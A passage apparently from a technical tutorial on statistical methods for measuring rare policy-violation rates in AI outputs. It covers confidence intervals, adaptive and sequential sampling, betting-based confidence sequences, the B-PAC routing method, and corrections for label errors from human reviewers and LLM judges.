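|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.23% to 0.87% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.31% to 0.98% | 0% to 0.19% |
| Exact | 0.27% to 0.98% | 0% to 0.18% |
| Betting | 0.21% to 1.13% | 0% to 0.37% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0% to 1.55% | 0% to 0.51% |
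| Hoeffding | 0% to 3.59% | 0% to 3.04% |

When there are no violations, the exact upper limit here is 0.18% instead of 0.15% because these intervals allow a 2.5% error on each side. For equally weighted labels of 0 or 1, the exact interval is narrower than the betting interval and has the same guarantee. Betting is useful when the values are losses of many sizes or labels with different weights, because no simple exact interval exists for them. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, betting intervals were clearly narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals when the values had low variance and a skewed distribution, as weighted violations do. The methods performed about equally when the values were evenly split between 0 and 1.

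A second version covers a fixed pool sampled uniformly without replacement. It replaces the candidate average m with the average the unlabelled outputs would need if m were true. If m is 1% for a pool of 100,000 outputs and the first 1,000 labels contain 5 violations, the other 99,000 outputs would have to contain 995, so the next bet is against 1.005%. This version doesn't directly cover outputs with unequal chances of being sampled. A team with a stratified sample can compute an interval for each band and divide the error probability among them, or it can draw with replacement and divide every weighted value by the largest possible one.

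Heavy weights remain a problem even then. In the design with weights up to 18, if the sample has no low-band violation, even the boldest possible bets leave the upper limit more than 3 points above the estimate. The exact limit for 100 labels gives about the same margin, because no method can get more information about the low band from those labels.

The stratified Wilson interval seems the best default for a stratified violation rate, with exact limits for any claim that needs a guarantee. A team should also report the number of labels and violations in each band, so readers can see where the estimate depends on very little data.

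### Planning the number of labels

To plan for a single estimate, Dobi and colleagues approximate the half-width h of a 95% interval for a rare rate θ as

h ≈ 1.96 × √(θ/ESS)

where ESS is Kish's effective sample size. Halving the interval therefore takes four times the effective sample. Like Kish's measure, the formula is pessimistic for a well-chosen design. For the Neyman sample of 2,000, it predicts a half-width of 0.38 points, twice the real one. When the band rates are roughly known, the variance formula for the planned design is a better guide.

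If the aim is to notice a change, the team needs the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true change that a test would detect with a given probability, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and two independent estimates with the same standard error, it is

(1.96 + 0.84) × √2 × standard error

With 2,000 labels chosen by Neyman allocation in each of two weeks, the smallest change the team could reliably detect is 0.39 percentage points, so it could detect a rise from 0.57% to 0.96% but not to 0.7%. To detect a change of a fifth of the current rate, the team would need about 16,400 labels a week, including every output in the high band. With uniform sampling, it would need about 40,600 a week.

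Pinterest samples daily and compares seven-day averages. If the daily errors are independent, averaging divides the standard error by √7, and the minimum detectable effect as a share of the rate is about 0.76 × h/θ, where h is now the daily half-width. Dobi and colleagues publish typical values for three policy areas. The last column below shows how many equally weighted violations a day would give the same precision, calculated with their formula and assuming the published effects refer to weekly averages.

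| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable effect, relative to the rate | Equivalent violations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% | about 620 |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% | about 530 |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% | about 900 |

Area C has the smallest detectable change and the fewest labels. The areas differ in how common violations are and how well the risk score works, so a label budget that suits one policy can be much too small or too large for another.

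Dobi and colleagues treat the formula as a best case because errors on nearby days are often correlated. If the correlation were 0.3 between neighbouring days and shrank by the same factor with each further day, the minimum detectable effect would be about 30% larger. They therefore check the formula against past fluctuations. In many of their policy areas, changes in content and in how the labelling model applies the policy matter more than sampling error, and extra labels don't reduce either.

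These formulas rely on the normal approximation, so a plan should also list the expected number of violations in each band. In the Neyman sample of 2,000, the expected number from the low band is only 1.2, which explains the poor coverage. A team can test a plan before paying for labels by simulating a few thousand draws from pools with plausible band rates, including a pool where the low band's violation rate is several times higher than expected.

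A team that wants to show that the violation rate is below 0.1% can label 3,000 outputs and hope to find no violations. If the true rate is 0.05%, the team has only a 22% chance of finding none. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 0.0035%.

### Failure rates near 1 in 100,000

At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the example pool would contain about one violation, and a uniform sample of 2,000 would miss it 98% of the time. Even labelling the whole pool would leave the long-run rate very uncertain, so the team needs more outputs and has to decide which inputs to run.

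*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, by Kim, Gu and colleagues, addresses this problem for models that are right 99.999% of the time. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate would take about 10 million uniformly sampled runs. The researchers tested three small models on school mathematics problems, varying the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. A program supplies the correct answers, so labels are free and the only expense is running the model.

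The failures were often concentrated on a few inputs. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. The method exploits this by learning which values cause failures:

1. It starts with uniform chances and runs the model on a batch of inputs.
2. It raises the chances of the names and numbers that appear in the failures, weighting each failure by the inverse of its relative chance of selection.
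3. It repeats this ten times, then mixes in a uniform share of 10%, 30% or 50%.
4. It estimates the failure rate from the weighted results.

The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, where a failure meant that the majority vote of 16 answers was wrong. On the same problem, the factor was 2.75 with 8 answers and 1.06 with 4. Most savings exceeded a factor of two, but some were close to one. Majority voting removes random errors and leaves the systematic ones that the method can learn, so the savings may be small for users who get a single answer. The savings are also measured in inputs, so 16 answers to the same input count as one run.

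The experiments don't yet show that the method works at five nines, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The lowest rate highlighted in the comparison of models was 0.025%, or about 1 in 4,000. The coverage check is also weak. The researchers kept results whose 99% intervals contained the true rate in at least 98 of 100 repetitions, but intervals with a true coverage of 97% would pass that check about 42% of the time. When a batch contains no failures, the method has nothing to learn from, so it leaves the chances unchanged. At 1 in 100,000, even a batch of 100,000 inputs would contain no failures 37% of the time.

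The uniform share limits what a team can conclude about failures the method never found. With a million runs and a uniform share of 10%, only the 100,000 uniform runs might test for an undiscovered type of failure. By the rule of three, that failure could still occur in up to 3 of every 100,000 runs, which alone would prevent the team from claiming five nines. A uniform share of 50% lowers that limit to 0.6 in 100,000 but leaves fewer runs for known weak points.

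For some problems, a million uniform runs produced no failures. The exact 99% interval then runs from zero to 0.53 in 100,000, which supports a claim of 99.999% reliability. At 95% confidence, about 300,000 runs without a failure would be enough. Either claim holds only for the chosen distribution of inputs. The researchers could define theirs exactly, but a team with real users would have to approximate it from logged prompts, which may not include rare prompts that cause failures.

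## Can labels be bought and results read as outputs arrive?

In most of the designs so far, the team fixed its labelling rates and its number of labels before it saw any results. A team that monitors a live assistant may instead want to label more outputs once violations start to appear, check the estimate every morning and stop when the answer is clear. Weighting can handle changing rates without modification, but repeated checks need a different kind of interval.

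### Labelling rates that react to earlier labels

Suppose outputs arrive one at a time. Before the team flips the coin for output t, it sets the labelling probability πₜ, using the output's score and every earlier label. Given that history, the indicator Iₜ is 1 with probability πₜ, so

E[Iₜ yₜ/πₜ | history] = yₜ

Each weighted label has the right expected value whatever happened before it, and so does their sum. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) uses this argument for live data, and LURE relies on a similar one. The argument doesn't cover the pilot labels that biased some of the stratified estimates earlier, because those estimates averaged all the labels in a bin instead of weighting each by its probability of being chosen when it was drawn.

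For example, a team might label 2% of outputs, but switch to 20% for the next 1,000 outputs whenever it finds a violation. A violation found at the lower rate counts as 50, and one found at the higher rate counts as 5. The violation that triggered the switch still counts as 50, because it had a 2% chance of being labelled. If the software logs the new rate for that output, the estimate will be too low.

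The variance estimate for independent flips also remains unbiased. Given the history, each output's error averages zero, so it is uncorrelated with earlier errors. The outputs may depend on earlier labels, for instance because engineers changed a prompt after a bad day. The estimate is then unbiased for the outputs that appeared.

### Why stopping early breaks an ordinary interval

Suppose half of all outputs break a rule. A team labels one output and stops if it is harmless. If it is a violation, the team labels a second output and then stops. The reported share of violations among the labels is 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which averages 37.5% instead of 50%. The labels are correct and the draws are random, but the average is too low because the team stops early only when the first output is harmless.

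Repeated checking also makes confidence intervals less reliable. An ordinary 95% interval misses the true rate in 5% of samples of a fixed size, but a team that checks after every batch has several chances to see an interval that misses. With normally distributed errors and equal batches, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% for five checks and 25% for 20. If the team keeps checking forever, a miss is certain, because the error will eventually exceed any fixed number of standard errors.

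Rare violations make this worse. A team that stops as soon as the interval lies below 1% will tend to stop after a run that happens to contain few violations, which is when the normal interval is too narrow.

### Test supermartingales and Ville's inequality

The betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, used earlier for fixed samples, also solves this problem. As before, the bettor starts with one unit of money, can't go into debt and chooses each stake λₜ using only past results. If the round's payoff is Dₜ, which may be negative, the capital K changes to

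Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ Dₜ)

In a fair game, the expected payoff is zero, so the expected capital after the next round equals the current capital. A process with this property is a *martingale*. If the game is fair or unfavourable, the expected capital stays the same or falls, and the process is a *supermartingale*. A *test supermartingale* is a supermartingale that starts at 1 and never goes below zero.

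In 1939, Jean Ville proved that the probability of such a process ever reaching 1/α is at most α. For α = 1/20, suppose the bettor quits on reaching 20 units. Quitting can't make an unfavourable game favourable, so the expected capital is still at most 1. If the bettor reaches 20 units with probability p, those cases contribute at least 20p to the expected capital, so p can't exceed 1/20.

Markov's inequality gives the same limit for a single time fixed in advance. Ville's inequality covers all times together, so the limit holds no matter how often the team checks or why it stops.

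To test whether a stream's violation rate is below a tolerance ε, the team can use the payoff

Dₜ = ε − Iₜ yₜ/πₜ

If the true rate is ε or more, the expected payoff is zero or negative, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The team can therefore declare the rate safe if the capital reaches 20 units. Running such a game against every candidate rate gives a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true rate.

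This protection need not widen the interval much. In the earlier comparison for 11 violations in 2,000 labels, the betting interval was only a little wider than the exact one.

### B-PAC reasoning

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies these ideas to choosing between a lower-compute model and a higher-compute "thinking" model. Its method is called B-PAC, where the B stands for "betting". The offline method *PAC Reasoning* fixes its threshold on a calibration set, whereas B-PAC starts without a calibration set and updates the threshold after every query. B-PAC can measure the loss of the lower-compute model's answer only when it also calls the thinking model.

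For each query:

1. The cheap model answers, and the system computes an uncertainty score Uₜ between 0 and 1.
2. If Uₜ is at or above the current threshold, the thinking model answers too, and the user gets its answer. If Uₜ is below the threshold, this happens only with a small probability ρₜ, the *exploration rate*. Otherwise the user gets the cheap answer.
3. If the thinking model has answered, the system records the loss lₜ of the cheap answer relative to it, a number between 0 and 1.
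4. The system updates a separate capital for each candidate threshold u, then chooses the threshold for the next query.

The chance of calling the thinking model, πₜ, is therefore 1 at or above the current threshold and ρₜ below it. The weighted loss for a candidate u is

Zₜ(u) = (1 − ρ_min) × lₜ/πₜ if the thinking model answered and Uₜ is below u, and 0 otherwise

Here ρ_min is the lowest exploration rate the system will use. The factor 1 − ρ_min appears because exploration sends some queries below the threshold to the thinking model, where they cause no loss. With an exploration rate of 5% throughout, a bad answer from the cheaper model found by exploration counts as 0.95 × 20 = 19.

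The capital for each threshold starts at 1 and changes by the factor

1 + λₜ(u) × (ε − Zₜ(u))

where ε is the tolerated average loss. If u is unsafe, this is a test supermartingale. Each query without an observed loss raises the capital a little, even if nobody checked the cheap answer, and each observed loss can reduce it a lot. The bet is the sum of the past payoffs divided by 1 plus the sum of their squares. It can't be negative or exceed 90% of the largest bet that keeps the capital from going below zero.

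The candidate thresholds in the experiments run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The system checks them in ascending order, stops at the first whose capital is below 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of an error, and picks the threshold just before it. If the lowest threshold fails, the system uses 0 and sends every query to the thinking model.

As in the offline method, this order avoids a penalty for testing many thresholds. The system can choose an unsafe threshold only if the capital of the lowest unsafe one reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this ever happens is at most α.

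With probability at least 1 − α, every threshold the system ever chooses has an expected loss of at most ε on a new query. This guarantee requires the queries to be independent draws from one distribution, but it holds for any uncertainty score. A poor score only makes the system call the thinking model more often.

### Results and baselines

Yu and colleagues tested B-PAC with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, an exploration rate of 0.7 for the first 200 queries and 0.05 afterwards, and α = 0.1. The best-known result comes from a stream of 4,379 open-ended instructions from the Magpie dataset and 100 harder reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). At a tolerance of 0.08, B-PAC sent 18.99% of the queries to the thinking model and used 58.63% of the tokens the thinking model would have used alone. The other model's answers account for about 40 percentage points of that 58.63%, so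 never calling the thinking model would have saved only about 60% of the tokens.

The tolerance of 0.08 limits the average loss on the Magpie answers, not the share of them that may be bad. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 1 to 10, and the loss is calculated by taking the difference in scores as a fraction of the scale, then taking the square root. An answer that scores one point lower has a loss of about 0.3, so an average of 0.08 would allow about a quarter of the answers to be one point worse.

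The offline method saved almost nothing on this stream, but the comparison was unfavourable to it because its calibration queries came from BBH. The results were closer when calibration and test queries came from the same dataset. On Magpie, B-PAC's threshold eventually rose above the offline one. On the MATH benchmark it came close, but a small gap in cost remained, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the 5% exploration.

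They also compared B-PAC with two prompting methods. *Chain of Draft* makes a model write shorter reasoning steps, and *NoThinking* makes it skip them. The tolerance was again 0.08. Token use is given as a share of what the thinking model would have used alone.

| Method | Average loss, MATH | Tokens, MATH | Average loss, MMLU-Pro | Tokens, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-PAC | 3% | 68% | 3% | 77% |
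| Chain of Draft | 12% | 96% | 10% | 74% |
| NoThinking | 16% | 77% | 12% | 77% |

Only B-PAC stayed within the tolerance. Its loss was less than half of what the tolerance allowed, partly because it begins by sending every query to the thinking model, which causes no loss.

Two other baselines update a threshold online. One treats every unobserved loss as zero and picks the highest threshold whose average observed loss is within the tolerance. Its loss exceeded the tolerance, as expected when the system observes only a fraction of the losses. The other uses the same weighted losses as B-PAC with Hoeffding's inequality, and divides the error probability among all future moments. It sent nearly every query to the thinking model, whereas B-PAC sent 47% on MMLU-Pro. By our calculation, at an exploration rate of 5%, the Hoeffding margin would still be about 96 percentage points after the 3,738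 MMLU-Pro queries and would take about 850,000 queries to fall below 8 points.

For questions with known answers, the tests used only queries that the thinking model answered correctly. The removed queries would have had zero loss under the offline method's loss, so removing them probably made the tests harder.

### What rare exploration costs

A low exploration rate saves calls to the thinking model once the threshold has settled, but it slows the search for that threshold. The bettor has to choose the bet before the next query, so the bet must be small enough to survive a loss with the largest possible weight. With a tolerance of 0.08 and an exploration rate of 0.05 throughout, the largest allowed bet is

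1/(0.95/0.05 − 0.08) = 1/18.92 ≈ 0.053

A query with no observed loss then multiplies the capital by 1 + 0.053 × 0.08, or about 1.0042. At an error level of α = 0.05, the capital has to reach 20, which takes about 710 queries even if the system never observes a loss. With a warm-up rate of 0.5, before the rate drops to 0.05, the largest bet is 1/(0.95/0.5 − 0.08), or about 0.55, so about 70 queries are enough.

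The largest bet is too risky, however, because one observed loss at full weight would reduce the capital to zero. The last column of the table therefore uses 90% of the largest bet, so such a loss would remove 90% of the capital.

| Chance of checking each query | Queries needed with no loss | Expected checks | Loss-free queries needed to recover from one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 710 | 36 | about 610 |
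| 50% | 70 | 35 | about 60 |
| 100% | 35 | 35 | about 30 |

With no losses, the number of checks is about the same at every exploration rate, so exploring rarely mainly makes the process take longer. But B-PAC also makes more calls to the thinking model during that time, because it sends every query there until the first threshold above zero passes. A system that explored at 5% from the start would make about 710 calls to gather evidence that 35 could have provided. During this phase no loss can have a weight above 1, so the proof would hold for bets up to 1/(0.95 − 0.08), or about 1.15, but B-PAC's formula limits the bet as if exploration had already started.

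Its warm-up period avoids most of this waste. With the experiments' settings, a threshold with no losses would pass after about 48 queries. Yu and colleagues found the two-stage rate more efficient than constant rates of 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 on both benchmarks they tried. A warm-up of ten queries was too short and a very long one wasted calls, but lengths in between gave similar results.

### When the queries change

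If the stream drifts, a threshold that was safe last month may be unsafe today. B-PAC has a second version for this case. It gives each candidate threshold u a share ν(u) of the error probability α and requires that threshold's capital to reach 1/(α ν(u)). With equal shares for 1,001 thresholds and α = 0.05, the capital must reach 20,020 instead of 20. In the example with 5% exploration, this takes about 2,350 loss-free queries instead of 710.

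The guarantee also becomes weaker. It now limits the average expected loss that the current threshold would have caused on all queries so far, rather than the expected loss on the next query. Queries with larger bets get more weight in this average. A long safe period can therefore hide a recent deterioration.

Suppose a threshold has gone 5,000 queries without an observed loss, with an exploration rate of 5% and bets at 90% of the maximum. Its capital is nearly 180 million units. If the cheap model then starts to give bad answers to 20% of all queries, all with scores below the threshold, the system will observe about one bad answer per 100 queries. The capital stays above 20 for roughly another 830 queries, during which users receive about 160 bad answers. The loss rate in that period is 19%, more than twice the tolerance, but the average over the whole stream is only 2.7%.

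Yu and colleagues nevertheless recommend the simpler rule for drifting data because it is more efficient and worked in their tests. They combined 1,500 queries from MMLU-Pro with 3,000 from BBH so that the queries became harder over time, and set the tolerance at 0.05. B-PAC lowered its threshold as errors increased and kept the average loss within the tolerance, while the offline method, calibrated on the easier queries, exceeded it. This result is encouraging, but a test on one such stream doesn't replace a guarantee, particularly for a sudden change after a long calm period. A team that expects sudden changes could restart the capital at regular intervals, but would then send more queries to the thinking model after each restart.

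### Calibrating a safety filter with few labels

Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro had already combined weighted labels with betting. One of their examples is a safety filter that scores each answer from a language model and replaces high-scoring answers with a standard reply. A team wants to block as few answers as possible while keeping the share of harmful answers that reach users below a limit θ. The filter starts by blocking everything and blocks less as evidence accumulates.

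*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) defines this kind of guarantee as a high probability that every setting in the sequence, not just the last, keeps the risk within the limit. Its second aim is for the risk to approach the limit from below as data accumulate, because a filter that blocks everything would meet the limit but have no practical use.

The method of Xu and colleagues differs from B-PAC in how it chooses what to label. B-PAC explores all queries below the threshold at the same rate. Xu and colleagues let the rate depend on the item, with a fixed minimum, and put the difference estimator inside the bet. If r is an item's loss and r̂ is a prediction of it, the payoff is

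θ − r̂ − I × (r − r̂)/π

Bad predictions slow the growth of the capital but don't affect the guarantee. The best prediction is the expected loss given what the team knows about the item. The best labelling rate is proportional to the square root of the expected squared prediction error, as in *Active statistical inference*. These choices maximise a lower bound on the expected growth of the logarithm of the capital, which approximately minimises the time until a safe setting passes.

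They compared four policies, with a limit of 10%, an error level of 5% and a budget of 30% of the items for the policies that select what to label:

- label every item;
- label a random 30%;
- set the predictions and labelling rates from an existing classifier's probabilities;
- start from those probabilities and correct them as labels arrive.

In the simulation, each item had a known probability of being positive, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss was a false positive. The best cutoff was about 0.55. Over 100 runs of 2,500 labels each, the two policies that used the classifier's probabilities were closer to that cutoff than the other two at every number of labels. The same happened on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where the system outputs a set of likely categories and the loss is 1 if the right one is missing. The two classifier-based policies performed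 almost identically on ImageNet, so correcting the probabilities added little. Each of the four policies chose an unsafe setting in fewer than 5% of runs.

The tests used fairly good classifiers (in the simulation, the probabilities were exactly right), so they give little evidence of how much a misleading one would slow the method down. The guarantee also assumes independent items from one distribution. B-PAC could probably use the same predictions and unequal labelling rates to reduce the cost of exploration, since its proof requires only that the system knows each labelling probability before the draw.

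### Sequential audits of a fixed pool

A team with a stored pool can also label one output at a time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. Election auditors work this way. *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections* (2023) simulates auditors who draw ballots at random without replacement and update test supermartingales until they confirm the announced result or have inspected every ballot.

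*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the share of the total reported money in a company's accounts that is misstated. Transactions therefore count in proportion to their reported value, whereas votes count equally. Let vᵢ be transaction i's share of the reported total and fᵢ the fraction of its value that is wrong, which an auditor has to establish by hand. The target is Σ vᵢ fᵢ. For a violation rate per view, vᵢ would be output i's share of all views and fᵢ would be its label.

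At each step, the auditor draws one of the remaining transactions with probability qᵢ, which may depend on everything found so far. To test a candidate total m, the bettor compares vᵢ fᵢ/qᵢ with m minus the misstatement already found, which is the amount that would remain if m were the true total. If m is the true total, the difference is zero on average, so the candidates for which the bettor's capital stays below 1/α form a confidence sequence. The auditor stops when the interval reaches the desired width.

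Suppose a ledger has one transaction of $700 and three of $100. If the first draw is uniform, the large transaction has a probability of 0.25, so its weighted misstatement could be as high as 0.7/0.25 = 2.8. If the draw is proportional to value, no transaction's weighted misstatement can exceed 1, which permits larger bets. If the auditor finds that $70 of the large transaction is wrong, the misstated share of the ledger must be between 7% and 37%, whatever the other three contain. Shekhar and colleagues tighten the betting interval by intersecting it with these certain limits.

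They also propose two ways to use an automatic score. If the score is known to be within a certain percentage of the true misstatement, the auditor can draw items in proportion to value times score. If its accuracy is unknown, the auditor draws items in proportion to value and uses the score only as a correction, with a coefficient learned from earlier audits. The coefficient shrinks towards zero if the score is uninformative.

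The simulations used ledgers of about 200 transactions, with a few large values and many small ones, and stopped once the interval was 5 percentage points wide at 95% confidence. Drawing in proportion to value needed far fewer audits than drawing uniformly. Without the limits that hold with certainty, uniform draws nearly always led to a full audit. Using scores within 10% of the truth to guide the draw reduced the number of audits further. Using scores as a correction helped a lot when they were strongly correlated with the misstatements and made little difference otherwise.

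A test on house sales from King County, Washington, gave similar results with samples of 250 sales. Corrections based on a score with a correlation of 0.82 saved more audits than corrections based on a score with a correlation of 0.71. The prices were real, but a model had generated the misstatements from the houses' features, so real accounting errors may be harder to predict.

Human reviewers often work in batches. Shekhar and colleagues allow for this by drawing a whole batch before any of its results are known, then updating the capital once with the batch's average payoff. The team can check the interval after each batch and stop whenever it likes, but a batch's results can't influence which items that batch contains.

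## What happens when labels or recorded probabilities are wrong?

Weighting corrects, on average, for which outputs are sampled, but it can't correct a wrong verdict, which gets the same weight as a right one. In the Neyman sample of 2,000 from the example pool, each low-band label stands for about 72 outputs. If the reviewer marks one harmless output in that band as a violation, the estimated total rises by about 72 violations.

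### Why false positives matter most

Let θ be the true violation rate. Let r be the labeller's recall, the share of violations it marks as violations, and let f be its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs it marks as violations. If these error rates are the same for all outputs, the weighted estimate averages

measured rate = r θ + f (1 − θ)

Labelling the whole pool would give the same figure, so more labels don't help.

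Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and the labeller catches every violation but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. The measured rate is 0.1% + 0.0999%, almost double the true one. If recall falls to 90%, the measured rate is still 0.19%. Dobi and colleagues point out that imperfect recall can lower the measured rate by at most the share of violations missed, while the relative error from false positives grows without limit as violations become rarer. The two errors cancel when the true rate is θ = f/(1 − r + f), which is 0.99% for the labeller with 90% recall. In the example pool, where the true rate is 0.57%, that labeller would give 0.61%.

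Pinterest therefore tunes its labelling prompts to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum recall. Because label errors usually inflate a low rate, the team also treats a sudden rise as suspect. It relabels the same items and sends the most influential positives to experts before accepting the change.

A team with a smaller sample can have an expert recheck every positive. With this labeller, the Neyman sample would contain about 67 positives. If the expert is right each time, the false positives disappear and the estimate averages 0.51%, which is too low only because the labeller missed some violations.

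### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the team knows r and f, it can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example pool, (0.612% − 0.1%)/(0.9 − 0.001) gives back 0.57%. The result is negative if the measured rate falls below f, and analysts then usually report zero.

In practice the team has to estimate r and f by comparing the labeller's verdicts with an oracle's, and the errors in those estimates add to the variance. If the three estimates are independent, the variance is approximately

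[Var(measured rate) + θ² Var(r) + (1 − θ)² Var(f)] / (r − f)²

For rare violations, the factor θ² makes the recall term tiny, so nearly all the extra uncertainty comes from f. The next table uses the Neyman sample and assumes that an oracle has also checked 200 violations to estimate recall.

| Method | Harmless outputs checked | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | +0.04 points | 0.12 points |
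| Rogan–Gladen | 1,000 | About 0 | 0.18 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 25,000 | About 0 | 0.14 points |

For a single estimate, the correction adds more error than it removes here, even with 25,000 checks. It becomes more useful when the team tracks the rate every week, because the uncorrected bias would not average out across weeks. But an error in f doesn't average out either if the team uses the same checks every week.

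Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors r and f. Its rule of thumb is that the correction is worthwhile when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the difference between model and human verdicts approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect.

The correction becomes unreliable when recall and the false-positive rate are close. If they are equal, the labeller flags violations and harmless outputs at the same rate, so its verdicts give no information about which outputs are violations, and the correction's denominator is zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes this case from its large-sample result.

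*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, simulated what happens near that point. Each run used 50,000 records, 30% of them positive, and a validation sample of up to 1,000. The estimates were stable for a labeller with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, but varied widely for one with 55% recall and a 45% false-positive rate. With 1,000 validation records, the variance formula gives standard errors of about 1.3 percentage points for the first labeller and 17 for the second.

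### Error rates from the same sampling design

Labellers rarely make errors at the same rate on all outputs. Suppose ours wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs in the high band, where many cases are borderline, but 0.5% in the middle band and 0.05% in the low band. Recall is 90% in every band. Over the whole pool, the false-positive rate is 0.125% and the measured violation rate is 0.64%.

If an expert checks the Neyman sample and the team simply counts errors, it will find a false-positive rate of about 0.54%, because the sample contains so many high-band outputs. The correction then gives

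(0.637% − 0.538%)/(0.9 − 0.005) ≈ 0.11%

instead of 0.57%. If the team weights each checked output by 1/π, it gets the right false-positive rate and the right answer. Dobi and colleagues make this point for views. When errors are related to an item's views or risk score, the measured rate depends on error rates weighted by views. They estimate those rates from a random part of the daily sample, using the same weights as for the violation rate.

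Error rates from a "gold set", a collection of items with expert verdicts, can mislead for the same reason. On Pinterest's gold sets for two policy areas, the majority vote of three human reviewers had false-positive rates 1.9 and 1.3 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. So a single reviewer wrongly flagged at least 1.9% of the harmless items in the first set. At that rate, false positives in our pool would outnumber violations by more than three to one. A single reviewer's rate may be much lower in daily traffic if the gold set has a larger share of borderline items.

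### When a judge model supplies the labels

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to judge models. A judge labels a large test set, and humans label a smaller calibration set used to estimate the judge's error rates. The confidence interval allows for sampling error in both sets.

In simulations with 1,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels, intervals from the judge's verdicts alone almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, so they could separate only chatbots with very different win rates.

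One could also estimate the rate directly from those human labels. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds of output, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a rate of 0.57%, the judge would have to be right about 99.4% of the time on both kinds for the correction to be more precise.

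Their variance formula also lets us compare Rogan–Gladen with the regression estimator. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With a very large number of judge verdicts, Rogan–Gladen has (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance of human labels alone, and the regression estimator has 1 − ρ² times that variance. The table applies both formulas to the two judges from the earlier example.

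| Judge | ρ² | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen | Regression estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% recall, 0.2% false positives | 0.55 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 80% recall, 1% false positives | 0.25 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

With the poorer judge, a team would need three times as many human labels if it used them for the Rogan–Gladen correction than if it ignored the judge.

The same problem occurred in a real application at Indeed. A language model classified about 4,000 records and marked 56.4% as positive. After people checked about 100 of them, the corrected estimate was 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If those 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given an interval about half as wide.

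The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over the difference estimator when the human labels come from outside the pool. It assumes only that the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same in the pool and the calibration set. The judge in Lee and colleagues' simulations has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate. If half of the outputs in the pool are positive, the judge marks 60% of them as positive. In a calibration set where only a quarter are positive, it marks 45%, which is 20 points too many. The difference estimator subtracts those 20 points from 60% and gives 40%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 50%. The difference estimator avoids this error when the team draws its human labels from the pool and weights them correctly.

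*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* falls between the two approaches. It finds the failure rate and the judge's recall and false-positive rate that together make the observed human and judge verdicts most likely, but restricts the last two to 75% credible intervals. Given the human labels and a flat prior, each interval contains the true value with 75% probability. Without the restriction, the method has the same large-sample variance as PPI++, the version of prediction-powered inference with a fitted coefficient.

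On a dataset of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, the restriction lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and used separate error rates for each group lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were few.

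If the ranges are wrong, the estimate will be somewhat biased. The paper's theory covers the simpler case where the team fixes both error rates at single values. A mistake in those values then leaves a bias that more labels don't remove. At a failure rate of 0.57%, an error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate causes 174 times as much bias as the same error in recall. The theory doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same labels, although the method worked well in the experiments.

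Rare violations also make the ranges less useful. If 200 uniformly sampled labels include one violation and the judge caught it, the 75% interval for recall runs from 35% to 94%. If a team can get human labels for a random sample of its pool, the regression estimator seems the safer default, because it doesn't require the judge's error rates to be constant or known.

### One calibration set for two models

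Reusing a judge's error rates from one model on another is particularly risky when estimating a loss gap. Suppose 12% of the current model's answers and 10% of the new model's are wrong. A judge catches 80% of the wrong answers from each model, but it also flags 5% of the current model's right answers and 8% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model phrases them unusually. The judge therefore marks 14% of the current model's answers and 15.2% of the new model's as wrong. If the team corrects both figures using the judge's error rates on the current model, it gets 12% and 13.6%, so the new model appears to be worse even though it is better.

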